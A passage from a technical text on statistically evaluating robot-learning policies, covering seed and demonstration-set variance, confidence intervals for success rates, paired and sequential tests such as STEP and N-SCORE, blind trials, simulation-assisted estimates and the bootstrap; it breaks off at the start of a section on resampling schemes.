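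Success rates varied less between Cowling's placements than between the grid-world maps. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 6 of 20 episodes from its worst placement and 17 of 20 from its best (p = 0.002). Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between placements, compared with 30 between maps. All ten placements lay within the area that the demonstrations covered, whereas the maps also differed in their walls.

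The worst placement for π0.5 was about average for ACT, which succeeded there in 11 of 20 episodes. This is an interaction between the kind of policy and the start state. If Cowling had chosen ten other placements, both the individual scores and the gap between ACT and π0.5 might have changed.

### Different training seeds

Even with 30 seeds, the seed component of 5.7 points for the agents without memory has a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7.3 points. For the agents with memory, the noise share of 16% implies real differences between agents of about 8 points. In Reveron-Fonseca's initial pilot of three seeds, the advantage of memory ranged from 17 to 42 points. Over 30 seeds, it averaged 25 points.

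In this experiment the seed fully determined the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random actions during training. When Reveron-Fonseca repeated six of the pilot runs on the same laptop, the final weights matched bit for bit.

The table below shows Cowling's results for the real arm as successes out of ten. Commas separate different trained policies, and an arrow marks a repeat test of the same policy. The last column compares the variation between policies with the variation that independent draws at a common success rate would produce, so 1 means that seeds made no visible difference.

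| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Variation relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 6, 6, 4 | 7, 10, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 1.4 (p = 0.16) |
| π0.5 | 4→5, 3, 4 | 4→8, 9, 7 | 9→6, 5, 7 | 6→8, 8, 8 | 8→7, 8, 6 | 1.3 (p = 0.25) |
| SmolVLA | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 | 3, 9, 3, 6 | 3, 4, 5, 2 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 1.6 (p = 0.06) |
| Diffusion Policy | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 4→7→8, 3→3 | 6, 0→0 | 3, 7→2 | 3.0 (p = 0.02) |

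The clearest difference between seeds was in Diffusion Policy with 100 demonstrations. One seed produced a policy that scored 6 out of 10, and the other produced one that scored 0 out of 10 in each of two evaluations. Both policies usually missed the ball at the first attempt, but the better one recovered and reached it in 7 of 10 episodes, compared with 2 of 20 for the other. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had done worse did better. Averaged over all evaluations, Diffusion Policy's success rate fell from 50% with 50 demonstrations to 20% with 100, but two seeds per size are too few to tell whether the extra data contributed to the drop.

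SmolVLA's seeds differed mainly in whether the arm started to move. After training on 200 demonstrations, the four policies mentioned at the start began to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten episodes and succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7. Once the arm was moving, their success rates were similar (p = 0.75). *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* tested the seed differences again across all five sizes and found p = 0.04 for SmolVLA and p = 0.11 for ACT. ACT's seeds nonetheless differed more than SmolVLA's in their error on held-out demonstrations, by 4% to 7%.

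For ACT and π0.5, the experiment found no seed effect beyond chance, but it could have missed a sizeable one. With only ten episodes per policy, the interval around each success rate extends about 25 points either side. A real standard deviation of 6 or 8 points between seeds, as in the grid world, would be very hard to detect in such data. The π0.5 row is even weaker evidence, because its three policies at each size came from only two seeds, with a small difference in how Cowling averaged the weights.

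Results in *WorldToken* seem to vary far less between seeds. Yang and colleagues trained two policies for each of 25 combinations of model size and number of demonstrations. The two success rates differed by 1.3 percentage points on average and never by more than 4.0. But each rate is an average over 23 tasks, so differences on individual tasks can cancel out. For example, two policies with 219 million weights, trained on 100 demonstrations per task, had overall success rates of 36% and 33%. The first switched on a microwave in 85% of episodes, compared with 47% for the second, but turned on a tap in 43%, compared with 61%. Someone who wants a robot for one of these tasks therefore faces much more variation than the overall rates suggest.

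Researchers had seen large seed effects in imitation learning well before these studies. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained the same driving network 12 times on the same data and tested it in a simulated town. They reported variability in success rate of 23% on empty streets and 42% in dense traffic. They call these figures variances but also describe them as how much the success rate can change, so it is unclear how to convert them to standard deviations.

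The comparison between their conditions is easier to interpret. Starting part of the network from weights already trained on photographs fixed much of the initial network across runs. This reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty streets, the easier task, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. The seeds also led to different driving styles, with one car often running into other vehicles and another tending to stop and run out of time.

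### Different demonstration sets

None of these imitation-learning experiments measured the variance between demonstration sets. Codevilla and colleagues did write down the decomposition that such a measurement requires. In the notation used here, with q for a policy's average score, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(q) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_U(q\mid D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_U[q\mid D]\big).$$

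The first term is the variance between seeds within a set, averaged over sets, and corresponds to σ²_U. The second term corresponds to σ²_D. Their 12 trainings on the same data estimate the variance between seeds for one set. They also trained four seeds on each of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, but those sets differ in size as well as content.

Cowling's design has the same gap, because all the policies at a given size shared one demonstration set. Comparing the results for 50 and 100 demonstrations doesn't fill that gap, because the larger set is the smaller one plus 50 new demonstrations, so the improvement reflects both the number of demonstrations and the quality of the new ones.

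*WorldToken* used a fresh random draw for most dataset sizes instead of nested subsets, but again every model and seed at a given dataset size trained on the same draw. The policies' error in imitating held-out demonstrations fell smoothly as the datasets grew, and for each of the five model sizes a simple power law accounted for at least 99% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. An unusually poor dataset would probably have pushed all five models above their curves at that dataset size, so the close fits indirectly suggest that the luck of the draw had little effect on the average error over 23 tasks. They are much weaker evidence about success on a single task, because task-level differences cancel in an average and this kind of error predicts success poorly.

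Other evidence suggests that the content of a demonstration set can greatly affect results. Cowling's recordings began with a median pause of 2.8 seconds before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy trained on them learned to stay still, and the arm never started in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut the pause from the same demonstrations and trained again, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 episodes, and the success rate rose from 3% to 33%.

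This change was deliberate, so it can't be used to estimate how much ordinary sets of equal size vary. Two sets recorded by the same person might share the pause and produce policies that behave alike. But a set from an operator who starts moving immediately could produce a very different policy, and σ²_D would include that difference if the claim is about demonstrations from operators in general.

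Experiments on reinforcement learning without demonstrations can also leave out a source of variation. All of Reveron-Fonseca's agents trained on the same 64 maps, and the seed changed the order in which an agent saw them but not the maps themselves. The seed component of 5.7 points therefore measures variation from retraining on those maps, and could be too small for someone who will generate new ones.

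Studies in which the seed also selects the demonstrations give only the sum σ²_D + σ²_U. To separate the two terms, Cowling could have divided the 200 training demonstrations into four non-overlapping sets of 50. Training ACT with four seeds on each set would have taken 16 runs, fewer than the study's 20.

Recording would have taken less time than training. At 17 seconds each, 50 demonstrations take about 14 minutes plus the time to reset the table, whereas one ACT training run took 4.6 hours. Testing is the harder problem, because with ten episodes per policy and a success rate near 45%, each demonstration set's average would have a standard error of about 8 points from chance alone. The experiment would therefore detect only large differences between sets. Researchers in the classifier studies described earlier could estimate the training set's contribution more easily because they generated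 artificial data and could test on as much of it as they liked.

### Why a component from one task doesn't apply to another

A variance component depends on the task, method, training budget and score, so it can change when the same agent trains for longer on the same task. In Reveron-Fonseca's first experiment, the scores of the agents with memory had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. In the second, the agents trained for up to 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, and their average success rate was 95%. The interval around that average implies a standard deviation of only about 3 points between seeds. Part of the reduction comes from testing each agent four times and choosing its best saved version, but agents that nearly always succeed also have little room to differ.

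Scores also can't vary much between agents that nearly always fail. With 12 demonstrations, Cowling's four ACT policies scored 0, 0, 1 and 0. With 50 demonstrations, the scores were 2, 6, 6 and 4, so the seed variance from the 12-demonstration runs would have been much too low for planning the 50-demonstration experiment.

The amount of variation also depends on how a policy fails. SmolVLA's seeds probably differed so much because some of its policies had copied the operator's initial pause more strongly than others, which would make the seed variance depend on a feature of the recordings. Cowling didn't retrain SmolVLA without the pause, but if trimming worked as it did for Diffusion Policy, most of the seed variance might disappear. ACT and π0.5 learned from the same recordings, including the pause, but always started moving.

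Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards an agent for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. Its critic learns to predict future rewards, either from single steps or from longer stretches of experience. Kleuker and colleagues tested several versions of the method on 14 tasks, typically with 64 randomly chosen settings per task, three or five training seeds per setting, and 50 test episodes per trained agent. They then divided the variation in scores among tasks, settings, seeds and episodes.

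Closely related versions of one algorithm, tested in the same way, differed widely in how much of the variation came from differences between tasks. On tasks with continuous actions, such as simulated walking, the share was about 75% for the versions that learn from single steps and 24% to 45% for the others. On tasks with a short list of possible actions, the pattern reversed. A share measured for one version would therefore have been badly wrong for another.

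Another problem is that shares always add up to 100%, so sampling a wider range of settings would reduce the share due to seeds even if results varied just as much between seeds. When Kleuker and colleagues kept only the best quarter of each method's settings, the shares for seeds and episodes rose. They also note that a method that fails everywhere has hardly any seed variation to measure.

Reveron-Fonseca therefore also recommends running a short pilot on the same task and testing each trained agent more than once. For imitation learning, the pilot would also need more than one demonstration set, or the plan will have no estimate of the variation between sets.

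## How precisely do test episodes measure one finished policy, or the gap between two?

A workshop that has trained its robot arm once and will never retrain it needs only the policy score. Statisticians have good methods for estimating this score, most of which take one line of arithmetic.

### Intervals for a success rate

Suppose the arm succeeds in 18 of 20 test episodes. If the episodes are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, the observed rate p̂ = k/n has variance p(1 − p)/n. The Wald interval, the standard one in introductory textbooks, puts the observed rate in place of the unknown p:

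$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

For 18 successes in 20 trials, the Wald interval runs from 77% to 103%, past the highest possible rate. For 20 of 20, the estimated variance is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 successes don't prove that the arm never fails. A policy with a true success rate of 95% will succeed 20 times out of 20 in 36% of experiments (0.95²⁰), and the Wald interval misses the true rate in all of those experiments, so its coverage is only 64%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, advises against the Wald interval for rates near 0% and 100% and recommends the Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval.

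The Wilson interval computes the variance from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. It keeps every p that satisfies |p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

When every episode succeeds, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), which is 20/23.84 or 84% for 20 episodes.

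The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the success rate at which getting 18 or more successes has a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which getting 18 or fewer does. For 20 of 20, the lower end solves p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83%. Coverage never falls below 95%, but it is usually higher because successes come in whole numbers, so the interval is a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage averages close to 95% but falls below it for some values of p.

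A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about p before the test. If every rate was considered equally plausible, then after k successes in n episodes the posterior, or updated belief, is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. If one accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the middle 95% of the posterior.

| Method | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
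|---|---|---|
| Wald | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

Apart from Wald, the methods agree to within about two points, and the number of episodes matters far more than the choice among them. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for 30 real trials per task. For a policy that assembled a gear in 25 of the 30, the interval is 66% to 93%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 points either side when the success rate is near 50%. *RoboLab* therefore treats results on single tasks as coarse indicators and recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about one task, which reduces the uncertainty to about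 10 points.

Someone deciding whether to install a robot may care only about how low its success rate could be. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, therefore compute only a lower bound. The Clopper-Pearson bound is lower than necessary because success counts are whole numbers, so the researchers add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count before computing theirs. Their bound holds with exactly the stated confidence and is as close to the true rate as any such bound can be. But two laboratories with identical results can report different bounds. For 38 successes in 50 episodes, the 95% bound can fall anywhere from about 64% to 66%, depending on the random number.

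That count comes from a real test of a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With other objects on the table, none of them red, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes, and the lower bound on its success rate was 64.1%. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound was 3.5%. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could accept the policy for the first kind of table but not for the second.

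### Intervals for a return

When episodes have returns instead of successes, the usual choice is the t interval used in the earlier example of five training runs. Suppose 20 episodes score between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√20 = 0.067 and the multiplier for 20 scores is 2.093, so the interval is 0.56 to 0.84.

This calculation assumes that averages of 20 scores roughly follow a bell curve, which may not hold if the policy occasionally fails badly. If one episode in 50 ends with a broken gripper and a very large penalty, about two-thirds of 20-episode tests will contain no such episode, and their t intervals will be too high and too narrow. If all 20 returns are equal, the t interval has zero width, like Wald's interval at a 100% success rate.

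Vincent and colleagues avoid any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let F(x) be the true share of episodes with a return of at most x, and Fₙ(x) the share observed in n episodes. With 95% confidence,

$$F(x) \le F_n(x) + \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ at once.}$$

For n episodes, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error of ε = √(−ln 0.05/(2n)), which is 0.274 when n = 20. Vincent and colleagues use an older exact result that gives about 0.265. If 3 of the 20 episodes scored below 0.2, then with 95% confidence, at most 15% + 26.5%, or about 42%, of future episodes will score that low.

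The same bound gives a worst case for the mean, found by moving the best 26.5% of the observed scores down to the lowest possible score, here 0. If those best scores were all 1, the mean would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44. A one-sided t bound for the same data would be 0.58, so the bound that makes no assumptions is much looser with only 20 episodes. However, it also provides a limit on how often the robot does very badly, which a mean can't provide.

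Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated policies for five tasks, with the colours of objects or backgrounds changed. They estimated the true performance from 1,000 episodes, then computed 100 bounds per task from 40 episodes each. The nominal 95% bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases for success and 91% to 97% for returns, about what would be expected from only 100 repetitions.

### What the intervals assume about the episodes

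All these intervals, including the distribution-free ones, require independent episodes drawn from one unchanging source. This condition fails in several common ways.

An operator who hand-picks 20 typical-looking start positions may unintentionally avoid the awkward edge of the table. The resulting interval describes the positions this operator would choose, and nobody can reproduce that choice. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of episodes and the rule for drawing start states before the first test.

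*Drifting conditions.* Cowling tested ACT in light of 223 to 394 lux and π0.5 about two weeks later in 117 to 209 lux. Light can affect results. Five Diffusion Policy networks trained on data that included the operator's initial pause began to move in 16 of 50 episodes in bright light but only 2 of 50 in dim light. Cowling measured the effect of light on only one ACT network and did not measure it on π0.5, so no interval computed from the episodes can include that effect.

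Suppose a laboratory tests one policy ten times from each of five fixed start positions, and the policy succeeds in 35 of the 50 episodes. The binomial standard error is 6.5 percentage points. If the true success rates of start positions have a variance of 0.05, the correct standard error is 5.7 points for the average success rate on these five positions and 11.5 points for the average on new ones. The binomial interval is slightly too wide for the first average and much too narrow for the second.

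*Pooled tasks.* A policy that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 30% on another averages 60%. With 50 episodes on each, the pooled binomial formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points. The correct figure is 3.9, because the design fixes how many episodes come from the easy task. Pooling therefore overstates the uncertainty here. The TRI LBM Team (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a large Toyota Research Institute study, considers the violation of the formula's assumption of equal success probabilities negligible in practice. But in a workshop where nine jobs in ten are like the harder task, the policy would succeed 36% of the time, far outside the pooled interval.

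*Episodes that affect each other.* *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) presents a benchmark for industrial robots that does not reset the scene between jobs, so a misplaced part can spoil the next job. It says that evaluators must either treat the whole run as the unit of analysis or model the dependence between its jobs.

### Two policies tested from separate start states

Suppose the workshop tests an old policy and a new one, each from ten positions drawn separately at random. The old policy succeeds twice and the new one eight times.

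Fisher's exact test treats the total of ten successes in 20 episodes as fixed. If the policies were equally good, all 184,756 ways of distributing those successes among the episodes would be equally likely. The old policy gets two successes or fewer in 2,126 of them, a probability of 1.15%. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of 0.023.

However, the workshop fixed the number of episodes, not the total number of successes. Barnard's test lets that total vary. For each success rate that the two policies might share, it adds up the probabilities of all results at least as lopsided as the observed one, then takes the highest sum as the p-value. For 2 successes against 8, the sum is highest at a shared rate of 50%, which gives a p-value of 0.012. Barnard's test usually detects smaller gaps than Fisher's but takes longer to compute.

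Cowling calculated with Fisher's test that two blocks of ten episodes must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. One success against six still gives a p-value of 0.06. Barnard's test lowers the requirement to five successes, with a p-value of 0.041 for two against seven, where Fisher's gives 0.070. Even so, ten episodes per block can only reveal gaps of 50 percentage points or more.

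Smaller gaps take far more episodes to detect. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 episodes per policy, using a test that detects the difference in 80% of experiments and raises false alarms in 5%.

### Two policies tested from the same start states

The workshop can also start both policies from the same positions. Each position then gives a pair of results, which a two-by-two table can summarise. Suppose there are 50 positions:

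| | Old policy succeeds | Old policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| New policy succeeds | 27 | 12 |
| New policy fails | 3 | 8 |

The new policy succeeded in 39 episodes and the old one in 30. McNemar's test ignores the 35 positions where both succeeded or both failed, because they don't favour either policy. At the other 15 positions only one policy succeeded, the new one at 12 and the old one at 3. If the policies were equally good, these 15 results would be like tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 3 or fewer heads in 15 tosses is 1.76%, and doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035.

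Fisher's test on the totals of 39 and 30 gives a p-value of 0.083, because it doesn't account for the same positions often being easy or hard for both policies. If position had made no difference, the two policies' outcomes would be expected to differ at about 22 positions, but they differed at only 15. Matching start states helps less when they have little influence on the outcome and most of the variation comes from chance within episodes.

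The totals alone don't determine the result of McNemar's test. The new policy could also have won 17 positions and lost 8, with 22 shared successes and 3 shared failures. The totals would still be 39 and 30, but the p-value would be 0.11. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) points out that most papers publish only an average success rate, so readers often can't tell whether an improvement is significant. Publishing the result of every episode would solve this.

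Cowling gives a real example with no detectable difference. Five pairs of π0.5 policies, one in each pair trained with averaging of the weights over time and the other without, ran on the same ten placements. The policies with averaging succeeded in 33 of 50 episodes and those without in 34. Outcomes differed in 19 of the 50 paired episodes. Only the policy with averaging succeeded in 9 of these, and only the one without in 10, so the p-value is 1.0.

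A p-value doesn't show how large the gap is. For 39 and 30 successes from separate start states, an interval that combines the two Wilson intervals puts the gap between 0 and 35 percentage points. Comparing the separate intervals by eye can mislead, because here they overlap (65% to 87% and 46% to 72%) even though the paired test finds a difference. If two intervals don't overlap, one can usually conclude that the policies differ. Vincent and colleagues use this as a deliberately cautious test, computing a lower bound for one policy and an upper bound for the other, each at 97.5% confidence. Their test needs a larger gap than Barnard's test does, but it also shows how good each policy is.

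### Why stopping at a significant result misleads

Robot tests produce results one at a time, so an evaluator can compute a p-value as they arrive and stop when it falls below 0.05. This makes a false positive more likely, because each look is another chance to get one. If two equally good policies have roughly bell-shaped average scores, testing at five evenly spaced points raises the probability of a false positive from 5% to about 14%, ten looks raise it to about 19%, and it approaches 100% if testing continues without limit.

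Adding ten more episodes because the first ten were inconclusive is the same mistake, since nobody would have added them after a significant result. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated pairs of equal policies, ran Barnard's test repeatedly as results came in, and found that the false-positive rate exceeded the intended 5%.

A sequential test makes repeated looks safe by demanding stronger evidence at each one. Their method, called STEP, constructs the stopping rule as follows.

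1. The evaluator chooses the permitted false-positive rate α, say 5%, and the largest number of episodes per policy, say 50.
2. After n episodes with each policy, the test needs only three numbers: n and the two counts of successes. The order of the results carries no further information.
3. STEP divides the permitted risk evenly over the trials. With 5% and 50 trials, each trial adds 0.1%, so the probability of having stopped wrongly by trial 20 may not exceed 2%.
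4. It considers the cases in which a false positive is most likely, namely those where both policies have the same success rate. For a fine grid of such rates, it computes the probability of reaching each pair of counts without having stopped earlier.
5. It then marks as many pairs of counts as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total probability within the risk allowed so far. Pairs that equal policies would rarely produce cost little risk, so they come first. On the boundary, the rule may stop with a probability between 0 and 1.
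6. It repeats the last two steps for the next trial. A computer can do all of this before the robot moves.

The evaluator can conclude that the old policy is better by using the same construction with the policies swapped. If the counts never enter a stopping region, the result is "no decision".

The rule can stop a comparison early when the first results are lopsided. Suppose the new policy succeeds in its first four trials and the old one fails in all four of its own. If both had a true success rate of 50%, the probability of this result would be (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, which is about the risk the rule allows after four trials. A lead of 26 to 24 is too small to justify a decision.

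The savings depend on the size of the gap, as the results of Snyder and colleagues show:

| Comparison | Success rates | Episodes available per policy | Episodes STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot folds a towel, early and late stage of one training run | 56%, 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Real robot cleans a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28%, 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Real robot puts a carrot on a plate, two pretrained policies | 68%, 76% | 100 | No decision |
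| Simulated robot puts a spoon on a towel | 8%, 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Simulated robot puts an aubergine in a basket | 40%, 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Simulated robot stacks cubes | 0%, 3% | 500 | 225 |

Each of the three simulated comparisons used α = 1% to keep their combined false-positive rate within 3%. STEP needed 392 episodes per policy across all three, while two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578. The paper's reported saving of up to 32% is relative to the test that needed 578. Compared with running all 1,500 episodes, STEP saved 74%.

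Setting a generous maximum adds few episodes. With a maximum of 500 instead of 50, STEP would have needed 23 towel-folding episodes instead of 19. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that confirming gaps of 8 or 9 points would require a maximum of 500 episodes per policy, about ten times the usual number in robotics papers.

STEP's guarantee covers only success-or-failure results from independent trials with a stable source. The towel test used each of five starting arrangements ten times, so its result is most safely applied only to those five. *HolidayFactory 1.0* adds that a sequential test on its unreset factory line would have to account for the dependence between jobs.

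### Giving partial credit

A success rate counts a robot that sets half a breakfast table the same as one that never moves, because both fail. Partial credit records how much of the task each robot finished, which can distinguish two policies in fewer episodes. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1 with a method called N-SCORE.

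The method works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evaluator starts with a stake of X₀ = 1. Before trial n, a formula chooses a fraction ξₙ between 0 and 1 using only earlier results. After both policies have run and scored r₁ (new) and r₀ (old), the stake becomes

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1+\xi_n(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big).$$

If the new policy is no better on average, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the stake isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the evaluator can check the stake after every trial, and can stop and declare the new policy better when the stake reaches 20.

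A larger ξ can end the test sooner but puts more of the stake at risk. With ξ = 1, each complete success against a complete failure doubles the stake, so five in a row raise it to 32 and end the test. But one complete failure against a complete success reduces the stake to zero, and no later result can restore it. With ξ = 0.5, a complete success against a complete failure multiplies the stake by only 1.5, so ending the test takes eight in a row, but the reverse result only halves the stake. N-SCORE estimates the distributions of the two scores as results arrive and adjusts ξ to make the stake grow as fast as possible.

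The guarantee limits the probability that the test favours the new policy when that policy is no better. One theorem in the paper reverses the condition, giving the probability that the new policy is no better when the test favours it. The method doesn't control that probability, which also depends on how many of the tested ideas were improvements.

*Beyond Binary Success* applied the methods to results from the Toyota study, which compared a policy trained from scratch with one pretrained on many tasks. The table gives the total number of episodes for both policies across five tasks. Where a test reached no decision, the total includes its full number of episodes.

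| Setting | Fixed-size test | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

On one real task, cutting an apple, success rates did not distinguish the policies within 50 episodes each, but partial-credit scores did after 29.

Most of the saving in episodes comes from giving partial credit. On success-or-failure data, STEP was faster than N-SCORE, and an older betting method called WSR, also using partial credit, needed only 260 real episodes. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage over WSR in comparing two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a pole-balancing task, where it needed 267 episodes per policy and WSR needed 677.

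N-SCORE needs independent pairs of trials and a score with known limits. It also suits only evaluators who want to measure average progress, which isn't the same as success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that flipped the pancake in all 23 attempts but got it onto the plate in only 4. Partial credit would give this policy a respectable score, which is useful to a researcher looking for the fault but not to someone who needs the task completed.

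Tests that stop early often do so during a lucky streak, so the observed gap tends to be too large, and an ordinary confidence interval computed then contains the true gap less often than stated. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends instead reporting a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that with 95% probability all contain the true value, however long the test continues.

### How Toyota ran blind trials

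Statistical tests can't correct for an evaluator who unconsciously sets up the scene more carefully for a favourite policy, or judges unclear outcomes in its favour. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called it a failure and the third a success. In Cowling's study, the operator knew which policy was running.

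The TRI LBM Team designed its study to prevent this. It compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot data with policies trained for a single task, using 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, the team ran each policy 50 times per task and condition.

The team grouped the real trials into bundles, each with one trial of every policy from the same starting arrangement, in random order. If the light changed during the afternoon, it changed for all the policies at about the same time. The evaluator didn't know which policy was which. To restore the arrangement between trials, the evaluator moved the objects until a live camera picture matched an image of the intended scene superimposed on it.

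Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each step of the task. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, some of them from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases and with individual answers in 6.3%.

The team showed the uncertainty for each policy by plotting the whole Beta posterior instead of an interval. It compared policies in pairs with a sequential test. Comparing k policies takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, so the team divided the 5% risk of a false positive among them. It didn't divide the risk further across tasks, so a figure with many tasks will probably contain a few false positives.

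Testing each policy on 200 simulated episodes was often not enough to show a significant difference on a single task. The policy that was pretrained and then fine-tuned was significantly better than the single-task policy on 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Across all tasks combined, it was better in both settings. The team warns that many robotics papers use far fewer trials and may be measuring statistical noise.

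### Using simulation to reduce real testing

Simulated episodes are cheap, but a simulator may make a task easier or harder than it really is. In October 2025, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, introduced a way to use simulation without trusting it. Their method, SureSim, runs the policy in n + N simulated scenes and repeats n of them, chosen at random, on the real robot. If f is the simulated score of a scene and Y the real one, the estimate is

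$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all scenes}} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{real scenes}} (Y_i-f_i).$$

The second term corrects the simulator's average error. If the simulated average is 0.70 and the real robot scored 0.08 lower than the simulator on the scenes tested both ways, the estimate is 0.62.

With many simulated scenes, almost all the uncertainty comes from the correction. Its variance is Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for real testing alone, so simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, then Var(Y − f) = 2(1 − ρ)Var(Y), so the correlation must exceed 0.5 for simulation to help.

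Badithela and colleagues tested a policy trained to pick up a tomato on about 120 different objects, most of them toy kitchen items. They built a simulated copy of each object from a photograph. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the average width of a 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which saved over 25% of the real trials. A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 and a saving of just over 20%.

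With the hardest starting position excluded, the correlation for that second policy dropped to about −0.05 and the advantage disappeared. The policy now did well on most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict which ones it would do poorly on. A laboratory should therefore measure the correlation on a few pairs before building thousands of scenes.

The method's guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated scenes come from the same distribution. In this experiment, the additional objects came from a different collection, filtered to resemble the real ones, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

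### Why these results don't extend to training methods

None of these techniques supports a claim about the method that produced a policy. The TRI LBM Team acknowledges that its intervals describe only the networks it trained and leave out the variation between networks that the same method and data could have produced.

In one of its results, the fine-tuned policy turned a cup upside down in only 33.5% of 200 simulated episodes and did substantially worse than the single-task policy. In 89 episodes the robot never left its starting pose. This fault may be typical of fine-tuning on that task, or it may vary from one training run to the next, as it did for SmolVLA.

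The workshop's two policies, with 39 and 30 successes, raise the same problem. In the earlier example with a 60% success rate, demonstration sets and seeds together gave the policies' success rates a standard deviation of 10 points. Two policies that one method trained on separate sets would then typically differ by about 14 points (10 × √2) and, if the differences follow a bell curve, by 18 points or more about one time in five. The paired test gives good evidence that the new policy is better than the old one, but a gap of that size could easily arise between two policies from the same method. Matching the start states does not reduce this variation. Pairing across training runs is a separate matter and requires several runs of each method.

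## How should a bootstrap resample training runs and start states?

A laboratory that has trained several policies with one method can use the bootstrap to put an interval around the method's average score. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as if they were all the scores the laboratory might have obtained. It draws a new sample of the same size from them with replacement, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all, and then recomputes the average. After thousands of draws, the spread of these averages estimates how much the average score would vary if the laboratory repeated the experiment.

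To get a 95% percentile bootstrap interval from 1,000 draws, Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, sorts the results and takes the 25th and 975th as the endpoints. For the arm's five success rates (78%, 62%, 86%, 70% and 74%), this method gives about 67% to 81%, compared with 63% to 85% for the t interval. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because resampling five scores understates their spread, and the problem gets worse with fewer runs.

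The bootstrap's main advantage is that it also works for quantities with no simple formula, such as a median or the ratio of two slopes. It can still be unreliable for small samples of successes and failures. If all 20 episodes succeed, every resample contains only successes, and the interval has zero width. Anglin found that the percentile bootstrap interval covered a true rate of 95% in only 66% of simulated samples of 20.

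### Four ways to draw

When several policies each have several test episodes, the laboratory must choose what to resample. The four schemes below differ only in that choice. Here n is the number of policies and m is the number of episodes per policy.

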